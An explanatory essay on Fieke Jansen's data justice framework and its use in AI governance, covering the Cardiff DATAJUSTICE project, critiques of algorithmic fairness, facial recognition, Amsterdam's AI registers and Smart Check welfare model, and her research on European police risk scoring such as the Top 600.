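# Fieke Jansen on data justice as a framework for AI governance

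## What data justice means in Jansen's work

Data justice is an approach to research and policy that treats the collection and use of data as a matter of social justice. It developed in the second half of the 2010s, mostly among scholars of media, law and development who thought the public debate about surveillance and "big data" had narrowed too quickly to privacy. Fieke Jansen, a researcher now at the University of Amsterdam, co-wrote one of its early statements in 2018 and then used it to study European police forces. The approach applies to AI because many of the systems in dispute rank people, predict their behaviour or recognise their faces. Someone who follows Jansen examines the people subject to such a system and the institution that uses it before examining the software.

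Jansen came to data justice from civil society. According to re:publica's profile of her, she set up and managed a digital emergency programme for human rights defenders at Hivos, a Dutch development organisation, and then led work on the politics of data at Tactical Tech in Berlin. She submitted a doctoral thesis at Cardiff University in January 2022. PublicSpaces' profile also lists a postdoctoral post there on data and labour in the Netherlands. She later founded the critical infrastructure lab in Amsterdam with Maxigas Dunajcsik and Niels ten Oever. Her concerns there include the electricity use of data centres and how governments permit them, according to the University of Amsterdam's *From geopolitics to geobacter* (2026).

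### The Cardiff project

Datafication means turning activity and behaviour into data that institutions can track, analyse and act on. Border officials do this when they enter an asylum seeker's fingerprints in EURODAC, the EU's asylum database, and employers do it when they use software to direct call centre staff.

Both examples come from DATAJUSTICE, a project that the European Research Council funded from 2018 to 2023. Lina Dencik led the project, and her team consisted of Jansen, Philippa Metcalfe, Javier Sánchez-Monedero and Jędrzej Niklas. It was based at the Data Justice Lab at Cardiff, which Dencik ran with Arne Hintz, Joanna Redden and Emiliano Treré. In their *Introduction to the special issue on Data Justice* (2019), these four trace the Lab's beginnings to Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures of mass surveillance. They also wanted a debate that took less of its agenda from the United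 States.

According to CORDIS's *Data Justice*, the EU's official account of the project, the team did fieldwork in three areas: asylum procedures in the UK and Greece; policing in the Netherlands, Belgium and the UK; and automated hiring and the management of call-centre and postal workers in Greece, the Netherlands and the UK. They found that marginalised groups often experienced data systems as particularly harmful, and that this harm was linked to their wider circumstances. Because the team chose areas that were already contentious, the finding is better evidence of how such harm arises than of how common it is.

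### The 2018 framework

The theory behind the fieldwork came out of a reading group that the team started in February 2018. That August, Dencik, Jansen and Metcalfe (2018) published *A conceptual framework for approaching social justice in an age of datafication* on the project's website, presenting it as the start of a discussion and inviting comments.

The Cardiff group begins from the limits of privacy and data protection. Privacy law deals mainly with individuals and the information others hold about them. The systems that worried the group sort whole populations, and may treat a person according to a category built from other people's records. Dencik and Sanchez-Monedero (2022), in *Data justice*, add that the outcry after Snowden encouraged the belief that mass data collection affects everyone alike, when most of the burden falls on poor and marginalised people. Also, as long as data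 remained a matter for digital rights specialists, groups that campaigned on racism or low pay had little reason to take it up. Earlier research by Dencik and others had found this disconnect among activists.

Dencik, Jansen and Metcalfe turned to the philosopher Nancy Fraser's idea of abnormal justice for a wider vocabulary. In an abnormal dispute, the parties disagree about what kind of dispute they are having as well as about what justice requires. In *Disputing the Substance of Justice* (2009), a lecture text on the Chinese website Aisixiang, Fraser gives the example of the 2005 quarrel over Danish newspaper cartoons of Muhammad. Defenders of the cartoons talked about a free press, while some opponents talked about blasphemy, others about equal respect, and others about Denmark's failure to integrate immigrants economically. Fraser sorts such disagreements under three questions, and Dencik,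 Jansen and Metcalfe find a version of each in disputes over data.

Data justice concerns more than who owns data, because people generate data in their dealings with one another, and organisations exercise much of their power by categorising, profiling and predicting. Jansen and her co-authors grant that treating data as a resource, like oil or money, and giving individuals ownership of it would correct some of the imbalance between them and the organisations that collect it. But a woman could own every record about herself and still be placed in a risk category that someone else drew up.

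One question in data justice is who may make a claim, and against whom. The usual answer is that citizens make claims on their own state. But data crosses borders, and the people who create it, the firms that collect it and the analysts who interpret it may not share a government. Jansen and co-authors give the example of the enforcement of data protection law, where institutions dispute the scope of a case as well as its merits.

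On *how* to settle the matter, they ask who should resolve an error or a bias in an automated government decision. A court may be unable to find out how the decision was made, since even the people who designed or used the system may not know. Computer scientists offer mathematical definitions of fairness, but it is unclear what gives them the authority to do so. Technology companies have also taken over some functions that used to belong to states.

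Fraser's questions help to diagnose a dispute. To say where research should start, the authors drew instead on two critics of ideal theories of justice. Both critics were responding to John Rawls, who sought principles for distributing rights, duties and goods fairly through a society's basic institutions.

They adopted the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen's complaint that theorists describe perfect institutions and neglect the lives people are able to lead. Sen's measure is capability, meaning what a person can actually do or be in given circumstances. On this view, a right of appeal does little for a benefits claimant who cannot find out that a computer made the decision.

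Dencik, Jansen and Metcalfe drew more on the political theorist Iris Marion Young, who argued that the distribution of goods usually follows from who makes decisions, how a society divides its labour and whose culture counts as normal. She therefore started from domination and oppression, and she learned what those were from the social movements that arose after 1968. In her account, a sense of justice comes from listening to social groups, not from surveying society from above. The three scholars thought this especially apt for data because critics so often object that officials use automated decisions to govern without listening to anyone.

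The authors describe, without quite resolving, the difficulty of listening to a group that does not know it exists. People know that they are migrants or women, and can organise as such. But software also groups people by web use or patterns of behaviour, and the members do not know that they belong together. The project's choice of groups avoids this problem, because low-waged workers, refugees and asylum seekers, and minorities whom the police target can all speak for themselves as groups.

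The authors define data justice as a way of studying how data practices prolong existing injustices or create new ones, starting from the communities affected. The analysis, they write, "does not necessarily start with the data system itself" but with the conditions in which people develop and use it. A study of automated hiring, for example, would first examine the labour market for low-paid work and why an employer wants to screen applicants in bulk, and only then the accuracy of the screening. The authors fault much earlier work on data justice, including work on biased algorithms, for starting with the data system and so promising technological solutions to social problems. They also argue that datafication extends old inequalities and is not a revolution in the structure of power. This historical claim is more contestable than their advice about where to start, which does not depend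 on it.

Not much of this is Jansen's alone. The concepts come from Fraser, Sen and Young, the framework is joint work, and Dencik had proposed data justice with Hintz and Jonathan Cable in 2016. In her thesis, *Data-driven policing*, Jansen (2022) uses the framework to criticise procedural justice, a theory that dominates research on the police. The theory, which goes back to the psychologist Tom Tyler, holds that people accept even unwelcome decisions when they think the procedure was fair. Jansen objects that this explains why people comply but leaves open what a fair procedure, or just policing, would be.

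Jansen also changes whom the researcher listens to. The 2018 text includes a commitment to attend to the lived experience of marginalised groups, whereas Jansen listens chiefly to "civic actors", her term for advocates who challenge police power. This is a reasonable reading of Young, who had learned from social movements, but an advocate may not want the same things as a teenager on a police list.

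### Other versions of data justice

Other scholars use the phrase "data justice" for projects with different aims, and Linnet Taylor's is the best known. Taylor (2017), in *What is data justice*, defines it as fairness in how people are seen, represented and treated as a result of the digital data they produce. Her three pillars are (in)visibility, (dis)engagement with technology, and antidiscrimination. The brackets in the first two cover opposite needs, both of which Taylor wants to protect. A person may need an aid agency to see her, for example, and may also need to stay out of a database. Taylor wants to supply an idea of justice that could guide data governance internationally, much as the rule of law depends on some idea of justice. Dencik, Jansen and Metcalfe distrust universal principles of that kind.

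Taylor has since made her version more practical. *Governing artificial intelligence means governing data* (Taylor, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) recasts the 2017 agenda as four benchmarks for governing data and AI. These are whether an arrangement strengthens public infrastructure and public goods, whether it includes the people it concerns, whether those people can contest it and hold someone to account, and whether it meets global responsibilities. The paper applies them to data trusts, data cooperatives, indigenous data sovereignty and several other models. An official could use this list as it stands, but could not do the same with the 2018 framework.

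Jansen's thesis presents Richard Heeks and Jaco Renken, who write about international development, as advocates of data as a tool for fairer distribution. On this view, better figures on the UN's development goals, for instance, would make poor people's situation visible and so improve decisions. Jansen answers that visibility does not reliably lead to accountability and that the argument can hide existing structures of power. Her reading of Heeks and Renken is narrow. In *Data Justice For Development*, they set out three mainstream views, which Heeks summarises on the Global Development Institute Blog as fair use, fair handling and fair distribution of data. They then criticise all three and argue for a structural approach as the foundation, with Young's work as one way to build it. Their theory is closer to Jansen's than her summary suggests, but Heeks is more willing than she is to turn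 theory into demands, such as informed consent, rights of access and laws against data monopolies.

### The objection about criteria

A regulator might find the 2018 framework persuasive and still not know how to apply it. Suppose a police force proposes to score men reported for domestic violence so that officers visit the highest-scoring men first. An organisation of survivors wants the system because officers have ignored their calls for years. An organisation of young men whom officers constantly stop opposes it because the score draws on records of those stops. Both groups speak from experience, so the advice to begin with affected communities does not settle whether the regulator should approve the system, forbid it or attach conditions.

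Fraser saw this problem. She thought that justice had at least three dimensions (economic distribution, cultural recognition and political representation) and that movements might reveal more, so she wanted a single principle that applied to all of them. Without one, she argued, there is "no way to evaluate claims across different dimensions". Her principle, participatory parity, is that social arrangements should let everyone take part in social life as peers. Injustice consists of institutional obstacles to that. To settle who counts, she proposed the "all-subjected principle", as she recalls in *Disputing the Methods of Justice*. Under it, everyone jointly subject to a structure of governance has standing in disputes about it. Neither principle would decide the domestic violence case mechanically, but the regulator could at least use them to work out what to compare and to establish that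 the survivors and the young men both have standing.

Dencik, Jansen and Metcalfe adopt Fraser's questions but not this part of her answer. They argue that people who set universal criteria tend to bypass the power struggles that data systems are part of, and that it matters more to understand where claims of injustice come from than to describe what justice should look like. Jansen adds in the thesis that an ideal theory is either too abstract to apply or carries the norms of the setting its author wrote it in. In 2019 the Lab's four directors went further, suggesting that treating data justice as a goal might only legitimise unjust structures and that it worked better as a form of critique, though they noted the opposing view that an ideal can guide reform.

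This is a good reply to anyone who wants a finished checklist. It is a weaker reply to Fraser, who left room for claims that no theorist had foreseen but still thought they needed a common measure. The framework also has more criteria than its authors imply. They commit themselves to alleviating unnecessary suffering, and they propose to examine how data systems affect people's political participation, life chances and access to fundamental rights. These are standards, but the authors have not ranked them or said how to trade one against another, which a regulator would need.

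The emphasis on listening has also drawn criticism. *The politics of data justice* (2025) objects that the field relies on participatory remedies, has said little about authoritarian countries, and treats the people concerned as decision-makers whom datafication does not change. *Advancing data justice research and practice*, an interim report in the OECD's online collection, similarly criticizes the first wave of this research for taking its problems and remedies mainly from Anglo-European universities. This criticism is awkward for authors who suspect that supposedly universal principles are actually local.

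### Dencik's attempt to recover the idea

Dencik (2025), in *'Rescuing' data justice*, argues that policy-makers, companies and much of civil society in Europe have absorbed the concerns of data justice but turned them into matters of individual rights and market correction. The EU's data protection law gives rights to individual data subjects. Corporate ethics teams look for bias in datasets but leave the business model unchanged. Under the EU's AI Act, justice is largely a matter of managing risks to fundamental rights, which firms can do with assessments and technical fixes. Dencik cites Jansen's thesis for the claim that civil society groups also put privacy and free expression ahead of racism and poverty.

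Jansen's remedy is to give data justice a collective basis. She borrows the notion of a rescue from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who wanted to rescue equality from liberal theories that confined justice to public institutions. She draws on the socialist tradition for justice as a critique of exploitation, and on feminist thinkers, including Young and Fraser, for justice as the empowerment of groups. In practice, this would shift attention from one person's data to effects on whole populations, and from data rights to institutions for collective decision-making. She points to research on workplaces in countries such as Germany and Sweden, where works councils or co-determination laws put employees in a stronger position to deal with data systems.

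Dencik's essay surveys tendencies without measuring them, and one of her own examples counts against her argument. Campaigners in the Netherlands defeated SyRI, a welfare data system, by persuading a court that it infringed human rights. Individual rights gave the judges a test to apply. The term "data justice" is loose enough to rule nothing out, so a company risks little by adopting it. This may even have helped the absorption that Dencik deplores.

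Her turn to collective institutions partly answers the objection about criteria, because it identifies who should settle a disagreement between groups, though not how. Here she draws on the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen, who wants democratic bodies to balance competing interests in data. But someone has to force such bodies into existence, and Dencik doubts that governance proposals can do so. Dencik (2025), in *What role can governance play in data justice*, welcomes the four benchmarks of Taylor and colleagues as a vision but argues that they will mean little without political mobilisation, at a time when powerful interests are promoting AI and marginalising governance.

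## Why a less biased system can still be unjust

In March 2019, Jansen applied the 2018 framework to an engineering problem in her essay *Engineering for social justice instead of fairness*. The essay was about a five-day winter school she had attended in Seville, organised by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The computer scientists there had mostly taught algorithmic fairness, the attempt to make a model's errors or outcomes equal across groups by a chosen measure. Jansen thought this left out much of what makes a police system just or unjust.

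In the second half of the course, her project group had to design facial recognition for the police by translating two values, privacy and security, into norms and then into software functions. The group chose an easy case by assuming that engineers had already removed most racial and gender bias, and that police would use the system only to find and arrest people on the watch lists of active investigations, never to predict or profile. They then discussed whether such a system could still reinforce inequality, and Jansen argues in her essay that it could.

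### The argument

Jansen started from *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* by Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019). They observe that researchers on fair machine learning usually draw a boundary around a model, its inputs and its outputs. Researchers can measure performance within that boundary, but fairness and justice are "properties of social and legal systems" such as criminal justice. Suppose a developer guarantees that a risk score for defendants keeps racial disparity below some limit. If judges follow the score only sometimes, or overrule it more often for one group, the guarantee no longer covers who goes to jail.

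Jansen then turns to the police, who decide where to use facial recognition, for which crimes and on which suspects. Her group had treated the watch list as given, but somebody compiles it. Her example is the Gangs Matrix, a London police database meant to curb gang activity. Citing 2018 reports by Amnesty International and the Monitoring Group, she writes that innocent people ended up on it because they were young black men who lived in certain neighbourhoods and had been stopped and searched.

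She contrasts them with the staff of Rabobank, a Dutch bank involved in rigging Libor, a benchmark interest rate. Dutch prosecutors declined to prosecute Rabobank or its employees because the bank had reached a financial settlement. People whose conduct had affected millions therefore stayed off police watch lists. Jansen concludes that "no engineering property can account for this societal bias", because the unequal choices are made before the software is used.

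Rabobank is the weaker of her two examples, because police use a watch list to find people whose whereabouts they don't know, and they could have found a banker at work. The case does show that officials decide whom to pursue before anyone compiles a list.

The argument also depends on the unequal choices lacking a good reason, a premise Jansen leaves mostly implicit. Police might send cameras to a district because its residents suffer more robberies and have asked for help. Jansen uses the history of policing and the Gangs Matrix to show that the reasons are often bad. This is fair evidence about watch lists, but weaker evidence about where police put cameras.

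### An invented example

Suppose police use a facial recognition system in two districts with 50,000 residents each. The system wrongly matches 1 in 1,000 faces in both districts, so it is unbiased by this measure. If police scan 50,000 faces in the first district and 5,000 in the second, they will get 50 false matches in the first and 5 in the second.

Now suppose that ten residents of each district are on the watch list and that the system recognises every one it scans. If police scan each resident at most once, they will find all ten in the first district and, on average, one in the second. In both districts five matches in six are wrong, so an auditor comparing error rates would again find no difference. If engineers eliminated false matches, police would still be ten times as likely to catch a wanted person in the first district as in the second.

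Real error rates can be much lower than this. Jansen cited a 2018 report in which the campaign group Big Brother Watch said 95% of British police matches were wrong. But *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that in a more recent trial, police on London's railways scanned more than 500,000 faces and got one false match. At that rate, the first district could expect about 0.1 false matches.

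This weakens the part of Jansen's case that rests on misidentification, but where police put the cameras matters as much as before. The Metropolitan Police fixed cameras to street furniture in Croydon, south London, for six months. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that more than 470,000 people passed them and police made 173 arrests. The force plans to put cameras in the West End and Soho next. To judge whether Croydon was a fair choice, its residents would need to know why police picked it, and they can't learn that from the error rate or the number of arrests.

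### Publishing how police use the system

To address this gap, Jansen suggested requiring yearly collection and publication of data on which crimes a tool targets, where and on which ethnic groups it is used, and where police act on its output. She conceded that this would not make the system fair, but it would let anti-discrimination groups challenge its use in court if police applied it disproportionately. In the invented example, residents of the first district would learn that police had scanned ten times as many faces there.

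Jansen thought individual data rights were not enough to challenge a policing system as a whole. They let a man who suspects he is on a watch list ask what data the police hold on him and contest his own entry. But most European police forces do not officially record ethnicity, so a community that suspects an ethnic pattern in policing has trouble proving it. The EU's 2016 directive on police data covers matters like privacy assessments, retention and audit trails, but in Jansen's reading it does not address the need for data with which to examine police practice.

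SyRI's defeat in court the following year complicates this because the judges relied on the individual right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, as noted in *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency. But the claimants were a coalition that included civil liberties groups and a trade union, which fits Jansen's view that an effective challenge has to be collective.

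Her proposal has a practical difficulty that she does not discuss. Police never speak to most of the people a camera scans, so to publish figures by ethnicity they would have to guess it from faces or infer it from census data. Guessing from faces would mean more of the surveillance she objects to. A court would also need a test for when a disparity is unlawful.

### Two replies from AI ethics

Mainstream AI ethics tries to govern AI through principles, value-based design, bias reduction and transparency. Its defenders can reply that fewer errors mean less harm, whatever else is wrong with the police. If engineers cut the false match rate in the invented example to 1 in 10,000, they would spare 45 people in the first district and four or five in the second a false match, so the most heavily policed residents would gain most. Jansen partly agrees, granting that lower error rates for women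 of colour might spread the harm of facial recognition more equally.

In *Predictive policing and algorithmic fairness*, Hung and Yen (2023) report the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's argument that well-built algorithms could reduce discrimination. He argues that human judgement is noisy as well as biased, meaning that it varies when it shouldn't, and that algorithms remove the noise. Hung and Yen agree that well-built algorithms are necessary, but after studying Chicago's risk scores they conclude that revising the algorithm helps only a little, because structural causes remain.

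A better tool could also make matters worse. *Data Science as Political Action* (Green, 2018) argues that even a perfectly accurate and fair risk assessment can make unjust practices look legitimate and hinder deeper reform. This is a prediction about how institutions behave, and it will not hold everywhere. It would hold in the first district if police took the tenfold improvement as a reason to scan each resident ten times as often, which would bring the number of false matches back to 50.

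The other reply is that value-based design already includes the question of who decides. Jansen's group was using a method presented by Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist who lectured at the winter school. In her talk slides, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, Dignum asks "Whose values?" and whether AI should do everything it can. Jansen calls the questions of who takes part in design and whose values count "crucial", so her essay extends Dignum's method more than it rejects it. More recently, Dignum (2025) calls the question of whether anyone should build a system at all "question zero", and wants marginalised people to help answer it.

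The exercise in Seville shows how such questions can be left out. The purpose and the two values had already been chosen when the group received its task, and equality was not one of those values. Green distinguishes ethics as philosophers understand it from ethics as the technology industry practises it, and Jansen's criticism is much stronger against the industry's practice.

Even Dignum's version differs from Jansen's approach. Designers can answer Dignum's questions before a system exists, but police keep choosing places and suspects for as long as they use it. In *Ethics by Design*, Dignum, Baldoni and colleagues (2018) insist that accountability must stay with the people who design, deploy or use a machine. But they concentrate on design and set legislation aside, whereas Jansen wants a legal duty that would bind the police after the system is delivered.

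### The dispute over city registers

Jansen's next dispute with AI ethics was about transparency. On 28 September 2020, Amsterdam and Helsinki launched public registers of the AI systems they used. Each entry was meant to describe what the system did, what data it was trained on, how the city had checked it for bias, and which official was responsible for it.

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Public Service* (2020), the philosopher Luciano Floridi welcomed the registers within weeks. In his view, they presented AI as ordinary municipal technology for jobs like parking control, which a city could govern under its existing practices. Other cities could copy the model and learn from one another's mistakes. He also thought officials would behave better if they knew someone might check, even if no one did. Floridi admitted that openness might not be enough to earn trust, and he wanted feedback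 with "real teeth" and a role for citizens in designing the services.

Cath and Jansen (2021), in *Dutch Comfort*, replied that the registers' omissions revealed the most. Registration was voluntary, and none of the eight entries covered welfare or law enforcement. Amsterdam listed its own parking-control system but not the scanning vehicles that companies operated in the city. It listed a crowd-monitoring experiment but not the police trials of facial recognition in the same locations. Two entries disappeared from the Amsterdam register while they were preparing their article.

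Cath and Jansen also doubted that scrutiny would change much, because it usually falls to a few overworked campaigners and journalists. They called praise for so limited a measure "ethics theater", like airport checks that reassure passengers without protecting them. Their main objection was that a register records systems a city has already decided to use, which makes AI seem normal and skips the question of whether the city needs it. They think AI is "rarely the right means" of delivering public services.

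The two sides are closer on accountability than the tone of the reply suggests, since Floridi had conceded that transparency might fall short. Their real disagreement is about whether cities should use AI. Floridi thinks using it intelligently is the right move for the foreseeable future. Cath and Jansen point to Dutch scandals in welfare and policing, which justify suspicion of AI in those areas, but they offer little evidence against software that sorts complaints about broken street lamps.

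Jansen's own 2019 remedy was also a form of publication, but it would have been compulsory and applied to the police. It would have covered both what a system was and how officers used it.

Amsterdam registered Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications, in 2023, although Cath and Jansen thought it unlikely that the most sensitive systems would ever enter a register. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, last edited in September 2025, lists the model as out of use. The entry still includes the claims that the model treats groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics and selects cases better than staff do, but the city's pilot cast doubt on both.

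### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare model

Amsterdam's Smart Check is close to the experiment that Jansen's group had only imagined, although it concerned welfare and Jansen was not involved. The city began work on it in 2019, hoping to investigate fewer applicants and find more faulty applications. It consulted experts, tested for bias and later gave journalists the model. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the measurements.

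The model scored applicants on 15 characteristics, such as their assets and earlier benefits, after learning from some 3,400 past investigations. It did not use gender or nationality. Whether the first version was fair depended on the measure:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the whole group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
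| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not warrant investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse on the first three measures and better on the last. The city chose to equalise the share of each group that was wrongly flagged, because a needless investigation hurts the person investigated and it wanted to spread that burden evenly. Selbst and colleagues had argued that mathematics cannot settle such a choice, and officials settled this one with a judgement about harm.

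The engineers then reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had warranted investigation, they gave more weight to applicants with Western nationalities and less to the others, and did the reverse among cases that had not. This almost eliminated the gap the city cared about, but the gap in the last measure grew, and the model became less fair to full-time parents.

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly better at finding faulty applications. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of the original bias. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed the excess flags by raising the threshold, but finds the reversal harder to explain.

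The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, says instead that false positives fell and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' version is more persuasive because it rests on detailed counts for each group, although the city supplied them and could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

In March 2022, the Participation Council, a 15-member body of welfare recipients and advocates, had told the city to stop. It objected that treating age as a sign of fraud was discriminatory, that processing everyone's data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and that there was a lack of democratic control. The city removed age and some other variables and carried on. That answered the first objection, but the other two would apply equally to a model with no bias, which is Jansen's point. A right to challenge decisions may not answer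 them either. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly raised benefit recipients' trust in AI.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, ended the pilot in November 2023, after the city had spent roughly €500,000, because the city could not rule out discrimination. Amsterdam never managed to build a nearly unbiased system, so Smart Check cannot show what one would have done. Defenders of fairness testing can also cite the pilot, because the bias figures gave Groot Wassink grounds to end it, whereas the council's objections of principle had led to changes in some variables.

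The city went back to using caseworkers, who by its own analysis wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, said that this was also a decision to use a biased process. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council replied that recipients had always called the old process discriminatory. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city against Smart Check, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to assistance but had never applied. Such a model would also make mistakes, but the people it wrongly flagged would get an unnecessary offer of help instead of an investigation.

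## What Jansen found among European police and their critics

For her doctoral thesis, Jansen asked police why they wanted data systems and asked their critics what was wrong with them. She set out to learn what data justice means in policing. As she analysed the interviews, she replaced this question with two others, about the nature of data-driven policing and how datafication relates to police power. Data-driven policing is her umbrella term for police use of data systems, including prediction, risk scoring and biometric recognition, which here means identifying people by face or voice.

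### How she did the research

Between 2019 and 2021, Jansen held 56 semi-structured interviews. Twelve were with experts such as regulators and technologists, and 24 were with police practitioners, a group that also included city officials and members of oversight bodies. The other 20 were with civic actors, who worked on digital rights, human rights, or racial and social justice. Nearly all worked in Belgium, the Netherlands, the UK or the EU's institutions in Brussels. She also sat in on police meetings and campaigners' closed strategy meetings, and read police manuals, evaluations and policy documents.

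The experts told her that police were trying out many tools, most of which would probably never reach everyday use, so she studied two functions, risk scoring and biometric recognition, across several countries instead of following one product. She chose four risk-scoring models in the Netherlands and the UK, which rank people by their estimated chance of offending or becoming a victim. She also chose five biometric recognition projects, including a trial at Brussels airport and Catch, a system that Dutch police use to search 2.4 million photographs of suspects.

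Many police were unwilling to talk to Jansen. British officers who worked on facial recognition declined or would not speak on the record, and so did many of those behind risk-scoring projects that had received bad press. The Metropolitan Police, which ran the Gangs Matrix, also refused. Her sample therefore probably leans towards people who were comfortable with their projects, and it leaves out some of the most disputed systems.

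### Amsterdam's Top 600

The Top 600 was the most established of the four risk-scoring models. Amsterdam's mayor started it in 2011, after several fatal robberies, believing that arrest and punishment were not deterring a small group of offenders. The city wanted a list of the 600 people most active in "high impact" crimes such as robbery, burglary and serious assault.

Jansen describes how analysts drew up the list twice a year. About 15,000 people had appeared in police records in connection with such a crime in the previous five years. The analysts selected those whom police had arrested as suspects in such a crime during that period and had suspected of a felony in the previous two years. This left two or three thousand names, which the analysts reduced further by shortening the periods by hand. They then checked the names against prosecutors' records. To qualify, an adult must have appeared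 before an examining magistrate in the previous five years, had at least three contacts with prosecutors and been convicted at least once. The thresholds for people under 21 were lower. Finally, the agencies involved discussed the names and settled the list.

Police kept a closer watch on the people listed, while other agencies tried to help them with debt, unemployment, addiction or psychological problems. Officials also intervened in their families, hoping to keep younger brothers and sisters out of crime. One agency coordinated all these measures, and no court had ordered them.

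The Top 600 counts as risk scoring, but it worked more by selecting people who met set criteria than by predicting what they would do. A senior information officer told Jansen that people on the list might reoffend but that nobody knew the exact size of the risk. People just below the cut-off often had as many problems as those above it, so the officer did not consider a borderline name a clear error. A man prosecutors had charged with kidnapping stayed off the list even if the team thought he belonged on it, because kidnapping was not one of the chosen crimes. The team refused to make exceptions because the criteria were the "legal justification for putting people on that list".

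The city had added the prosecutors' criteria so that the list would reflect what people did and not just whom the police watched. This was sensible, because a conviction takes more evidence than an arrest. But prosecutors mostly deal with people the police bring to them, so the criteria could not undo the police's earlier choices about whom to pursue.

When burglaries and robberies declined, the city added criteria to the programme rather than shrinking it. The new criteria covered men under thirty with records of both hard drug dealing and violence or weapons, because politicians feared that cartels would recruit them.

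The Top 600 has since lost its political support. In November 2023 the WODC, the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, published a comparative study of reoffending among people on the list. Mayor Femke Halsema promised in response to consider new aims and a different target group. According to Gemeente Amstelveen's *Ontwikkeling Top600* (2025), a letter to the council of a neighbouring town, the study was the direct reason for replacing the Top 600 and two related programmes with a single method from 2026. The city also planned to drop the name, according to NL Times' *Amsterdam changes approach against Top 600 repeat offenders* (2025).

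### Why police wanted the scores

The West Midlands Police developed a predictive model to show that data science was worth having. This fits poorly with the usual explanation for predictive policing, which is that forces with less money use data to deploy officers more efficiently. The force gave its data to the consultancy Accenture and asked what it could find. Accenture found a link between offending in a group before the age of eleven and serious violence later in life. Acting on that seemed too contentious, so the force applied the same idea to offenders it already managed. Its model used fifty variables from eight police databases to predict which thieves and fraudsters would move on to more harmful crimes. A detective superintendent admitted to Jansen that this was probably not the force's most pressing problem.

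ProKid, a Dutch model, began with a police forensic psychologist who objected to waiting until children turned twelve, when prosecutors can first charge them. ProKid-12 scored younger children on incidents in which police had recorded them as suspects, victims or witnesses, and on incidents at their home address. Police could then alert care services. For ProKid-23, which covers people up to age 23, the developers replaced incidents at the home address with the records of co-suspects. Jansen's 2020 slides, *When policing meets care; a Dutch approach to preventing crime*, list ProKid-12 as active, and ProKid-23 and the West Midlands model as still in development. The fourth model, for domestic violence, was part of a Hampshire chief superintendent's doctoral research, and he did not yet know whether his force would pay for it.

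Jansen concludes that police adopt these systems to fix problems they see in their own organisation and to look competent, which she calls the organisational optimisation logic. She argues that police blame crime both on the person who commits it and on their own failure to prevent it. A risk score addresses that failure. It turns a politician's vague demand into a list of names, justifies what officials do to the people on the list, and gives separate agencies a reason to work together. Biometric systems also help police with their image. Officers believed the public would blame them for not using every tool available, and when Jansen asked why they wanted the technology, they often asked, in effect, why they shouldn't have it too.

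*The Practice of Predictive Identification* (Jansen, 2024) makes the stronger claim that predictive systems are "not about prediction, nor about efficiency". This overstates her evidence, since her interviewees praised efficiency, and better coordination between agencies is itself a kind of efficiency. She has a better case against the narrower idea that police use prediction to save money. The Top 600 took a lot of staff time, and the West Midlands force had to get its old databases to work together before it could build anything. Much of her account of the Top 600 comes from one interview with the information officer in January 2020. The other three models had different origins, but she traces none of them to a plan to save money.

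Jansen observes that a profile does not have to be true for police to show politicians that they are tackling a problem. If police benefit from a list whether or not it predicts anything, critics will not get rid of it just by showing that it predicts badly. The Top 600 partly supports this, because it ran for twelve years before the WODC study, but evidence about reoffending eventually led to its replacement.

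Some senior officers were wary of the scores because, if a model flagged a boy who later killed someone, politicians and the press would ask why nobody had stepped in. A district chief also feared that neighbourhood officers would end up doing social work they weren't trained for. Yet a policy adviser told Jansen that police could no longer do without risk assessment tools and that the only question left was how to use them responsibly, which skips what Dignum calls question zero, whether to use them at all.

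### The politics of injustice

All the civic actors worried about discrimination, but they disagreed about where it came from. Jansen sorts their views into privacy, human rights and race lenses. The differences are easiest to see in Sensing, a Dutch pilot in which cameras checked passing cars against a profile of "mobile bandits", whom police defined as thieves and pickpockets from Eastern Europe. Through the privacy lens, the problem is surveillance, since police kept data on every driver for a month. Through the human rights lens, it is unlawful discrimination, since the state used nationality as a stand-in for ethnicity. Through the race lens, the problem is that police had decided which people were criminals long before the pilot, and Sensing gave them another way to pursue those people.

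Advocates who worked with targeted communities described harms that a complaint about data would not cover. They spoke of a "criminal justice trap", in which an early caution makes the next stop more likely and families come to feel that social support depends on cooperating with the police. At campaigners' meetings, Jansen heard of families who had called the emergency services to calm a violent situation at home. The calls led to entries in their children's police records that marked the children as at risk, and some families became reluctant to call again.

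A campaigner can object to Sensing through all three lenses at once, but Jansen argues that once a debate centres on technology, people rank the complaints without admitting it and put privacy first. She calls this the politics of injustice. A social justice advocate told her that it was very hard to get funding for work without a digital element. A legal practitioner said that judges who have decided a case on privacy often decline to consider discrimination. The judgment against SyRI likewise rested on the right to private life. In Brussels, policymakers mainly consulted digital rights groups about new technology, and one digital rights advocate reported almost never seeing Muslim or anti-racist organisations invited.

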